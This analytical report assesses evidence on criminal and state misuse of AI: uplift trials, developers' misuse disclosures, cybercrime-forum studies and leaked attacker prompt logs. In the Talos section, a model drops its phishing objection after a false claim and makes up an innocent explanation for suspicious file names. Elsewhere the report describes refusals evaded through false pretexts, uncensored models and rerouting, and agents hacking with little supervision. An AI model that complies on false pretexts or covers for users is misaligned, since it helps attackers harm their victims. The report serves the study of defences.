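Experts working without AI had been scored on four of the problem sets, and the novices with AI outscored them on three. The novices scored 27.7% on a test of virology troubleshooting, compared with 22.2% for the experts, but the experts led by 32.5% to 25.3% on a test of molecular biology. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison is weak evidence of what they could do with days to work on a problem.

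The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices with AI. The novices seem to have rejected the models' correct answers or failed to elicit them. Safeguards did little to hinder the novices, since 89.6% of those with AI showed no sign of difficulty in getting past them.

The study has weaknesses that a larger trial would avoid. Much of the written work came from just ten people, who switched between conditions in a fixed pattern, not a random one. Some participants had experience in testing AI models, which an average beginner lacks. Everyone knew whether they had AI. The researchers paid most of the written-task participants by the hour, with no reward for good answers, so those without AI may have tried less hard. These problems could inflate the estimate, but they probably don't account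 for a threefold rise.

Both studies can be right because they measure different things. A novice can answer a question by copying what the model writes. In a laboratory, someone has to turn the answer into living cells and correctly assembled DNA, and a mistake at one stage can block everything after it. Novices who had more than tripled their score were also still wrong about four times in five and got only a quarter of the molecular biology questions right, so it isn't surprising that people with similar help struggled to assemble DNA.

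One of Zhang and colleagues' results supports this reading. In a virology design task, the researchers gave every novice the key scientific paper, and the AI group did no better than the control group (53.4% against 58.2%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper removed the need to search the literature, which is where AI might have helped most. If they are right, the same model may help someone who doesn't know what to read a lot, but help someone who does very little.

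### Developers' trials with newer models

Developers' own uplift trials have been rare and small. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, listed such a trial for only one of seven major developers, Anthropic, which had given groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Since then, Anthropic has run several trials on more capable models and published the results in its system cards, which describe each model's tests and risks.

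The most informative comparison appears in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates 16 working hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the work. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete procedure. Five runs in which the model worked as an agent, without a person, averaged 4.0 failures, so the human contributed little, as in Zhang and colleagues' study.

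These figures are uncertain because the groups were small. In an earlier round, ten people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, a better result than for its successor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 may have been worse at this task, but the Opus 4.5 group also had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours, and chance alone could produce a gap of one failure between two groups of ten.

The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a trial in which seven chemists with doctorates used the model to plan a novel chemical agent and three others had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the control group, but the size of the effect is very uncertain because that group had only three people. In biology, five teams of three planned catastrophic attacks with the model's help. They felt it had helped moderately or a lot, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic has since stated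 that its assessments show Claude Fable 5, which the June card also covers, could give a malicious actor capabilities not available anywhere else. The card's controlled comparison is far too small to establish this, though it may be true.

Anthropic has also tested whether AI can replace specialist knowledge, using the harmless task of protecting rice from an engineered fungus. In June, two of three teams led by general microbiologists outscored all three teams led by specialists in plant disease. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 for its September 2026 card, the specialists scored slightly higher, though the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The exercises suggest that AI narrows the gap between a trained biologist and a specialist, but because every team had the model, they don't measure how much AI helps beyond what the internet already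 provides.

Results for written plans have changed since 2025, mainly for people who already have scientific training. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 reported that users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. None of these trials required laboratory work, so they can't show whether the Active Site result would be different today.

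### Hacking, fraud and persuasion

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled trial of AI-assisted hacking that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill, half of them using 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, attempted three simulated attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Most of the effects on completion were not statistically significant, and almost everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI. Within months, a retest with newer models produced sharply different results.

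The novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller study by Che, Poveda and colleagues, found a similar advantage. Its 38 novices made 101 attempts at hacking tasks, and those with code from mid-2025 models got 0.88 of a step further on average than those with only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which compared results task by task, also favored the group with AI code, but the difference was not statistically significant.

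Less than a month after the RAND trial became public, its researchers published a retest, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). They gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model act as an agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the full set cost less than $20. The human participants had spent up to eight hours on them. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

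The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out such attacks. No novices took part in the retest, so this is an inference, but a fairly safe one given how little the researchers had to do. No one was actively defending the targets. The usual comparison also becomes less useful when an agent does the whole task, because the person's skill then hardly affects whether it succeeds. Experiments with people can still test whether beginners choose a workable target, get past refusals and know what to do with the access they gain. In the original trial, half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up requests.

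Fraud and propaganda need a different design because success depends on how the target responds. Researchers can randomly assign targets to receive different messages, without having anyone play the attacker. Kreps and Kriner did this with letters to US state legislators and found that AI-written letters were no more likely to get a reply than human-written ones. But a model can write thousands of letters at very little cost, so a propagandist would gain mainly from making more attempts, the term a in the decomposition. Likewise, a model that only matches a human fraudster's success rate can still multiply losses tenfold if it lets the fraudster email ten times as many people.

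### Volunteers, short trials and ageing models

Participants in these experiments worked under conditions that were harder than a real offender's in some ways and easier in others. Active Site's volunteers could not send emails, post questions in forums or study the tasks at home, as a real offender could. But they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials, hide their work or risk prison. Hong and colleagues left acquisition and laboratory set-up out of the trial and gave each task separately, so even someone who passed all five had not shown that they could run the whole project alone. Nobody knows how far these differences offset one another.

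An analyst also shouldn't apply a result from one class of actor to another. For example, the value of p measured among undergraduates doesn't hold for a trained microbiologist, who starts with a higher chance of success and may be better able to use the model's advice. The trials with trained scientists are the smallest, with as few as three people in a group.

The Active Site trial also limited volunteers to 156 hours in the laboratory, while a determined actor might spend years. The AI group was further along at almost every step, but the trial can't show whether more time would have turned that lead into more completions or let the internet group catch up.

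Finally, it takes months to recruit people, run a trial and analyse the results, and new models appear in the meantime. Active Site's volunteers finished in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. Researchers can partly address this by keeping the tasks and conversations from a trial and running newer models on them, as RAND and SecureBio have done. This costs less than a new trial and can show that an old result no longer holds, but measuring the new uplift still requires people.

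## Misuse found by AI developers on their own services

Much of the evidence on N (the number of actors) and a (how often they try) comes from AI developers, who can see what people ask their models to do. Their reports are strong evidence that many kinds of misuse happen, but much weaker evidence of how often.

### How developers find misuse

Developers often begin a search for misuse with classifiers, automated filters that scan conversations for signs of prohibited use. Classifiers can block a response or flag an account for human investigators, who try to find out who runs it and which other accounts belong to the same operation. Outsiders also send tips. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group, and a Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI. The developer then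 bans the accounts, shares technical traces such as web addresses with other companies and the authorities, and adjusts its classifiers to catch similar activity. Google lists much the same measures for its Gemini models.

These methods work best when a conversation looks harmful in itself, but many conversations involved in misuse do not. In the dating-app network that Anthropic found, each exchange read like ordinary role play, and only someone who could see the whole business would have recognised the deception. A buyer who sourced equipment for Russian defence customers sent requests for quotes and supplier details that each looked routine on their own.

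Some attackers also hide by stealing a legitimate customer's access key and mixing their traffic with the customer's own. One hacker did this for a month. Others use services with "zero data retention", which means the developer doesn't keep the conversations. Bans may not last. After Anthropic banned one platform that resold access to its models, the operator returned within days.

A developer also sees only part of an operation. Anthropic often catches propagandists while they are still planning and writing, but loses sight of the material once they publish it elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), threat actors may use different companies' models at different stages of their work.

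### The study of 832 banned accounts

The most systematic of these publications, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify the activity under MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, so the 832 are not a random sample of the accounts Anthropic banned over that period. Someone who asked for one malicious program and left was probably less likely to be included than someone who worked with Claude for weeks.

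The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. They add these components, whereas conventional risk formulas multiply them. Suppose, with invented numbers and equal weights, that an actor scores 0.9 out of 1 on the first two components and 0 on impact because nobody has found a victim. Multiplication gives 0, but addition gives 60 out of 100, so the case still gets attention. However, the score can't serve as p or h in the decomposition, and Guru and colleagues say that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

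Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. The researchers found that 574 actors (69%) sought help developing tools, nearly all of them malware, and about 65% sought to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used AI for "lateral movement", moving from one machine to another inside a breached network. They had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Some of that gap may come from how the score is calculated, since an actor already inside a victim's network is likely to rate higher on impact.

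The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted attackers are growing in number and becoming more dangerous, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their data support the claim about danger better than the claim about numbers, because the share can rise without any increase in the number of higher-risk accounts. If each half-year's sample contained 100 higher-risk accounts, and the number of low-risk accounts fell from 200 to 79 because investigators had started to concentrate on serious cases, the higher-risk share would still rise from 33% to 56%.

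Some evidence points to a real change in attackers' behaviour. Searching for user accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. But new detectors aimed at activity inside networks could produce the same pattern. A more capable model can also contribute more to the same request, which would raise scores even if attackers hadn't changed. Part of the rise is probably real, but an analyst shouldn't use the 1.7-fold increase as a growth rate for N.

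The account behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that a state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into targets around the world. The model ran commands, exploited weaknesses, stole credentials and made tactical decisions, and needed people only at a few key moments. According to Guru and colleagues, the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

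The campaign used 30 of the catalogued techniques, compared with a median of 16 per account, but many medium-risk actors also used 30. It differed from theirs because the group had built software around the model to link the stages of an attack with little supervision. MITRE ATT&CK has no category for this, so a developer that ranked accounts by the number of techniques could easily have underrated the most serious case in the study.

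### Autonomous attacks since November 2025

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse covers seven harm areas. The table gives one example from each.

| Harm area | Example | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | One hacktivist attacked European political organisations | Access to the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Influence operations | A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites | Little visible engagement from real readers |
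| Surveillance | A Chinese unit that monitors religious affairs adopted an AI assistant | One office produced thousands of investigations a month, work that had once taken many teams |
| Scams and fraud | A Chinese studio ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps | AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
| Biological misuse | Scientists sought help with five research programmes | No known harm, and unclear intent |
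| Conventional weapons | A buyer sourced equipment for Russian customers | Some of the orders were for the defence industry |
| Distillation | Seven Chinese laboratories covertly copied Claude's abilities | Hundreds of thousands to more than 151 million exchanges for each laboratory whose total Anthropic gives |

The results in the table mostly measure access or activity. None measures money lost or the number of people hurt, so even well-documented cases provide little information about h.

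In the hacktivist case, a single French speaker attacked political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The hacker took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party donors and members, and built a search engine on the dark web that let anyone look up people linked to the targeted political movement. Anthropic says that campaigns like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. The hacker succeeded against 14 of 42 targets, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often such attacks succeed. Anthropic chose the case because it was notable, and hacktivists who failed against all their targets would be less likely to appear in such a report.

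According to Anthropic, the methods of the November 2025 campaign have since spread to every class of actor it investigated. Google's reports describe a similar change. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not yet seen advanced hacking groups or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities", and wrote that threat actors were beginning to show interest in agents. Its November report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold" and describes actors moving from simple prompts to autonomous systems made up of several agents.

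Google Threat Intelligence Group's May report drew on Gemini's records and on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. An investigation that starts with a victim can uncover attacks that used another company's model or an open-weight one, neither of which would appear in Gemini's records. Because the two developers' evidence has different gaps, they are less likely to be misled in the same way, so their agreement makes it more likely that autonomous attacks have really become more common. It doesn't establish how common they are. Kidwai (2026), in *Google Issues Ominous Warning*, quotes the company's claim that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", which could be true whether there had been few such attacks or many.

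Autonomy is also a poor measure of severity. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it found. Agents mainly reduce the effort each attempt takes, which makes more targets worth attacking.

### How far influence campaigns reached

Anthropic measures the reach of propaganda with the Breakout Scale, on which Category One means the material stayed within one community on one platform and Category Six is the highest level of spread and impact. Of the eight influence operations it rated in September, one was in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages but reached only Category Two. The Category Four operation, in the Central African Republic, broadcast its material every day through an established radio station.

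OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) reports much the same pattern in two campaigns. Stories the operators placed in established media reached more people than posts from fake social media accounts.

A Russian campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operatives claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. A Polish news site then covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. OpenAI called this the widest-reaching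 influence operation it had come across.

AI probably contributed little to that reach. The operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and AI-made fakes were a minority of their work. A forged letter could have fooled a school in the same way twenty years ago. The case is therefore better evidence of the absolute risk from Russian propaganda than of the marginal risk from AI.

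The Iranian campaign provides a better case for uplift. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors under seven invented names. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the campaign's social media comments attracted little attention, but nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The follower count is an upper limit on that outlet's Facebook audience, and nobody has reported how many people read the articles. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write text that legitimate outlets would publish.

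These operations reached few people partly because they were detected early. Anthropic stopped several of them before they had built an audience, and some might have grown. Even so, the French agency had months to find readers for thousands of articles and apparently found very few. Multiplying the number of articles by a fixed harm per article will greatly overstate the harm such a network does.

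### The biology cases

Anthropic believes it was the first company to disclose evidence of possible misuse of its service for biological weapons when it published five ambiguous biology cases in September. All five involved working scientists, so they are not evidence about beginners like those in the Active Site trial.

In the most worrying case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity better. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. The platform's developers later built a way to send requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them.

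In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models restricted the researcher to older, weaker models, whose help Anthropic judges was mostly clerical. An unidentified customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. Claude did not refuse, because the application's stated focus was weakening the virus. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins that might be developed into painkillers or poisons. The classifiers let most of that work through by design, because they are meant to keep novices away from known weapons.

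Some details look suspicious. For example, one of the toxin researchers told Claude to keep the identity of the agents vague in progress reports to a national research programme. But scientists may hide their work because they fear competitors, or because they are using a service that their country isn't allowed to use. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that Claude is contributing to imminent biological threats. Whatever the scientists intended, the cases show that skilled people with laboratories want these models enough to evade restrictions, which removes one reason for thinking N must be close to zero for state programmes.

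Anthropic also looked at 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This finding is closer to a rate than anything in the five cases because it covers a defined period and population. However, Anthropic did not say how many of the 35 had notable potential for misuse, which would have been the most useful number for an estimate.

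### From cases found to cases that exist

Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. The ratio of nine influence cases to one dating-app case therefore doesn't show how common propaganda is relative to fraud. Routine fraud might be far more common but not interesting enough to publish.

Even a full list of detected cases would give only a minimum. To estimate the true number, an analyst has to divide the cases found by the detection rate, the share of all cases that the developer finds:

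*actual cases = cases found ÷ detection rate*

Suppose a developer finds 100 cases of misuse in a year. There were 200 cases in total if it detects half of all misuse, but 2,000 if it detects only 5%. Calculating a rate also requires the number of users. With 10 million users, those totals would mean one case for every 50,000 users or one for every 5,000, and with 100 million users both rates would be a tenth as high. Guru and colleagues do not give a detection rate or the number of Claude's users, so nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from their 832 accounts.

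Changes in the detection rate can also distort trends. If the developer finds 100 cases one year at a detection rate of 5%, and 200 the next year at 10%, the published count doubles even though the true number stays at 2,000.

The detection rate probably also varies between actors. Suppose a developer publishes 100 detected cases, 90 involving novices, whom it catches half the time, and 10 involving professionals, whom it catches 5% of the time. The actual totals would be 180 cases involving novices and 200 involving professionals. Professionals would account for a tenth of the published cases but more than half of the real ones, and they are also likely to do more damage per case. If professionals attract more investigation, however, the published cases could overstate their share.

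A published total of banned accounts would be a poor measure of how many people misuse a service. A propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, while the account in the poxvirus case served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Copying could also dominate a total of bans, as it does a total of messages. Alibaba and Moonshot, two of the companies that copied Claude, used about 10,000 fraudulent accounts between them, roughly 12 times as many as Guru and colleagues studied. Counts of flagged conversations are also a poor measure, because they include false alarms and one persistent user can have thousands of conversations flagged.

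A developer could estimate its own detection rate by comparing two ways of finding misuse. Suppose classifiers find 60 operations, outside tips lead to 40, and 12 operations appear on both lists. The classifiers have caught 12 of the 40 that outsiders knew about, or 30%, which suggests a total of about 200 operations (60 ÷ 0.3). This assumes that the two methods are independent. If both tend to catch the same careless actors, the true number is higher. Reviewing a random sample of users avoids that assumption, but the sample must be very large. If one user in 5,000 is misusing the service, a review of 10,000 users will find about two.

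### Incentives and outside checks

Developers choose which cases to publish, decide who was responsible and judge how much their own model helped. They have reasons to exaggerate, because a dramatic case makes the company look vigilant and its model look powerful, and may also support policies that the company favours. Anthropic concludes from the biology cases that only verified users should have access to the most advanced biological capabilities, and it accuses competitors in its distillation cases. Developers also have reasons to understate misuse, since publishing a case means admitting that somebody got past their safeguards, at least for a time. It isn't clear which incentives are stronger. Evidence from criminal forums conflicts with the developers' reports, which is a reason not to rely on those reports alone.

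Outsiders can check propaganda cases much better than biology cases, because propaganda leaves public traces. NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the fake Iranian authors on a single website, and All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed the identities of people in the Central African operation. In the biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, the countries, and specific agents and techniques, to avoid exposing scientists who may be innocent. This is reasonable, but readers then have to trust Anthropic's judgement in these cases, where it matters most.

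Some of the evidence comes from the threat actors, who have reasons to exaggerate. The Russian operatives claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. A Turkish company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia recorded millions of views on its own dashboards, but Anthropic could not verify the figures.

Despite these problems, developers have information that police, victims and academics can't easily get, such as plans that nobody has carried out yet and the instructions an attacker gave. Their reports deserve considerable trust on whether a type of misuse exists and how it works, because inventing a case would be risky and other companies often receive the technical traces. Their claims about uplift deserve less trust, because when Anthropic says that one person did the work of a team, it has no control group and can't observe what the same person would have done with another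 model.

### Why the strongest models hardly appear

Only one of the misuse cases Anthropic published in September, a distillation case, involved either of its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Safeguards are probably part of the explanation, but the models might be missing from the other cases for several other reasons.

The general public had no access to Mythos, so most threat actors couldn't have tried it. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card in June 2026, about six months into the nine-month period the report covers. Weaker models were also good enough for much of what the attackers wanted, as none of the cyber operations relied on an entirely new technique. The people most able to get past a strong model's safeguards may also be the best at avoiding detection.

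Fable's absence from the published cases would be more informative if Anthropic had also published each model's share of use. If Fable handled 5% of all activity over the period and attracted misuse at the same rate as the other models, there would be about a 21% chance that none of 30 randomly selected cases involved it (0.95³⁰). The published cases aren't a random selection, so the real probability is even less certain.

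People who avoid Fable may still misuse other models. The distillation exception appears to involve Zhipu, a Chinese developer that tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities. It abandoned the attempt when Fable's safeguards degraded its results. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

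## Evidence from criminal forums and attackers' own machines

A developer can no longer monitor a threat actor who switches to an open-weight model on their own hardware. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) includes forum posts that recommend the switch for this reason. Whichever model offenders use, researchers can still read what they write to each other, and sometimes the files they leave on their machines. Forums also give some idea of whether offenders find AI worth using, because they include people who tried it and gave up, or never saw the point of it. A developer's records cover only people who used its models.

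### The Cambridge study of cybercrime forums

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) uses the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Its dataset is the 97,895 threads that mentioned AI and started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. Two researchers read and classified 3,203 of these threads, and one read more than 20,000 further discussions less formally.

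The researchers selected the 3,203 threads in three ways. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 from topics identified by a statistical model. A language model picked out the other 2,603 as discussions of AI-assisted coding or hacking. These threads were longer and more detailed, but Hughes and colleagues say that on their own they would have given a "wholly misleading" picture, because other uses of AI were far more common in the random samples. Any collection of cases assembled by searching for AI-assisted hacking has the same problem.

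Forum users mainly used AI in low-margin schemes that already depended on automation. Some filled websites with machine-written text to rank higher on Google and earn advertising money. Others ran social media bots, sold AI-written e-books, or generated text, voices and pictures for romance scams. The returns were often small, sometimes a few hundred dollars a week, and users still did a lot of editing and account management by hand.

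AI also damaged some of these businesses. Operators of spam websites blamed Google's AI summaries for falling traffic, and romance scammers complained that potential victims were talking to chatbots instead or had become more suspicious. The success rate per message may therefore fall as the number of messages rises.

Unskilled offenders gained little, and usually did better with scripts that other people had written and tested. Those who benefited from coding assistants could mostly program already, and used the assistants for ordinary software tasks. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a model discovering a new vulnerability, and almost no discussion of agents running the logistics of a criminal business.

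Criminal chatbots such as WormGPT, which their sellers advertised as free of safeguards, attracted more curiosity than use. Most of the discussion was requests for free access and speculation about what the tools might do. People who said they had developed one of these products admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot, and that ChatGPT could give the same or better results. From early 2024, interest shifted to getting around mainstream models' refusals. By the end of that year, users were complaining that methods were hard to find and often stopped working within a week.

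The researchers later extended the data to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. From January, forum users adopted Claude for coding on a large scale, much as the software industry did. Beginners still complained that they couldn't produce anything useful with it, and people who had finished an AI-assisted project often couldn't make money from it. Hughes and colleagues summarise their advice to governments and companies as "don't panic".

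Anyone can join these forums, so the study provides little information about closed criminal groups or states. The researchers also found almost no direct evidence on deepfakes in commercial fraud, which they think more professional groups carry out elsewhere.

### Fraud on the Dread forum

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, looked at where AI comes up in the course of a fraud. They collected about 373,000 posts and comments, dated February 2018 to January 2026, from nine communities on Dread, a forum that people reach through the Tor anonymity network. They assigned each community to one of six stages:

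1. capability, meaning hacking tools and infrastructure
2. acquisition of stolen cards and personal data
3. exchange of fraud techniques
4. forgery of identity documents
5. execution against banks
6. extraction, or laundering the proceeds.

A search for 32 AI-related expressions found 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.3% of the total. The hacking community accounted for 682 of them (62%). Only eight came from the last two stages, three from execution and five from extraction.

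The figure of eight is low partly because the communities for those two stages are small. They produced 4.7% of all the content, so if people mentioned AI equally often at every stage, there would have been about 52 mentions, more than six times the actual number.

The reason for the shortfall is less clear. A launderer has little reason to mention which program wrote an email. The search terms included "ChatGPT" and "deepfake" but not "AI" by itself, so the count would miss a post saying only that "AI" had made a fake document. Sundriyal and colleagues accept that their data cannot show whether the cause is a real limit on AI's usefulness, slow adoption, or reluctance to discuss live operations on a semi-public forum. The first mention in the execution community came 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in the extraction community after 27 months, which is at least consistent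 with slow adoption.

Sundriyal and colleagues found that AI talk on Dread is concentrated in hacking, while Hughes and colleagues found that AI was mainly useful in fraud and spam. Both findings can be true, because Sundriyal and colleagues counted mentions, so idle speculation counted as much as a report of a successful theft. When Hughes and colleagues read threads about AI and hacking, much of what they found was speculation. The Dread figures are therefore better evidence of where offenders talk about AI than of where they profit from it.

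### What attackers asked their models to do

Prompt logs provide more direct evidence of use, because they contain the attacker's requests and often the model's responses. In August 2026 Talos, Cisco's security research group, published an analysis of logs and related files from attackers who used tools such as Claude Code and Codex. The attackers had accidentally exposed these files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos does not give a total number of logs or attackers, but its counts for individual cases range from two very long sessions to 64 sessions.

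The requests fell into three groups: writing malicious software, expanding criminal operations, and searching for vulnerabilities. The table shows six of the cases.

| Operation | Operator's skill, as Talos judged it | What worked | What failed or met refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding targets with traffic from Android TVs | Little understanding of programming | A basic attack tool | The model increasingly refused to help fix and extend it |
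| Bulk email to old or third-party addresses | Experienced in email, novice to intermediate in software | A platform holding tens of millions of records | Email authentication never worked, and Gmail began limiting the messages |
| Stealing passwords and keys from web servers | Intermediate in running attacks, novice to intermediate in software | Data from 54 targets | Unreliable code, and features that didn't work as described |
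| Attacking Telegram apps that handle cryptocurrency | Not rated | A stolen database of more than 1,300 users | The first model refused, so the operator moved to an uncensored one |
| Testing Brazilian websites, some of it possibly authorised | Junior to intermediate in security, weaker in software | Working test tools | About 1.9 million password guesses without a login |
| Getting into camera-streaming services | Not rated | Recordings taken without an account | An attempt to take over a server |

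Talos concludes that the results depended largely on the attacker's existing skill. Novices could produce malicious tools that technically worked, but they couldn't improve them much. The most capable operators built systems that ran with little supervision. One of these systems, Hephaestus, carried out break-ins from reconnaissance to lasting access without human involvement and compromised a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia.

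However, AI did not replace every kind of skill equally. The bulk-email operator understood how mail providers judge senders but left nearly all the programming to the model, sometimes with an instruction as short as "u do it". Talos judges that AI significantly expanded what this person could do. The model supplied the programming skill the operator lacked, although much of its work was fixing faults it had introduced.

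Talos also found that safeguards gave little protection. Most attackers got help by making simple false claims about their authority or purpose. In the email case, the model first objected that the messages were "phishing-adjacent", but dropped the objection when the operator claimed that the recipients were former users of his website. The model also made up an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies. Some refusals held. In the Brazilian case, the model refused to run an attack on a live website without written authorisation.

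This seems to contradict Hughes and colleagues, who found good evidence that safeguards were holding offenders back. The difference may be partly because many forum users wanted a model that would discuss anything illegal, while the attackers in the logs often asked for work that a system administrator or security tester might also need. Someone who gave up after a few refusals would also leave a short log that was unlikely to become a case study. Safeguards probably deter casual users more than they hinder people who can describe their work in professional terms. To measure the effect of safeguards over time, Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of services that sell fake nude images of real people.

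The Talos cases can't show what share of attackers use AI, because anyone who doesn't use it leaves no prompt log. They also come from people who failed to protect their own files, so the most careful professionals are probably missing. Finding AI on an attacker's server doesn't prove it contributed to the crime. One operator had as many as 582 hijacked machines mining cryptocurrency at once and used AI throughout the server environment, but the conversations Talos recovered do not link AI to the mining software. The operator got into many of the machines because their owners had never changed the default password.

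### Does AI lower the skill that cybercrime needs?

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026), which described the French-speaking hacktivist, claims that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". CyberScoop paraphrases this as saying that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. Hughes and colleagues, however, conclude from data up to July 2026 that only people who already had skills were using AI coding tools effectively.

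Anthropic's claim is about what is possible, so a few clear cases are enough to support it, whereas Hughes and colleagues describe what usually happens in a large community, which a few exceptions would not refute. The clearest exception so far comes from the security researchers OALABS, who recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a compromised server. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker often gave only vague instructions, while Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote the attack code and collected the data. This is strong evidence that a novice can now break into real companies, but it doesn't show how many novices do so or how many fail.

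Most of the examples Anthropic gives to support its claim, including the hacktivist's campaign, show AI saving attackers labour more than supplying skills they lacked. It is a serious problem if a skilled attacker can do the work of ten people, but this is not evidence that an unskilled attacker could do the same.

In Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation (r = 0.28) between an actor's technical skill and the rest of the risk score, but neither the score nor the sample was designed to measure how often novices succeed.

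The forum studies and Anthropic's cases also cover different people. Many people on open forums want a small, steady income, and learning to break into a company's network would not help them much even if AI made it easy. Anthropic's cases involve people who had already chosen a target and were using one of the best models available. A finding that most forum users gain little from AI may therefore reflect their goals as much as the models' abilities.

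Timing explains some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. The main Cambridge sample ends in December 2025, and RAND's retest showed that agents had become much better at hacking by April 2026. The threads from 2026 should reflect some of this improvement, but beginners in them were still complaining. Most of those threads came from the language-model search, which favours discussions of AI coding and so should have made successful novices easier to find. But 575 threads is a small sample, and it can't cover anything released after July.

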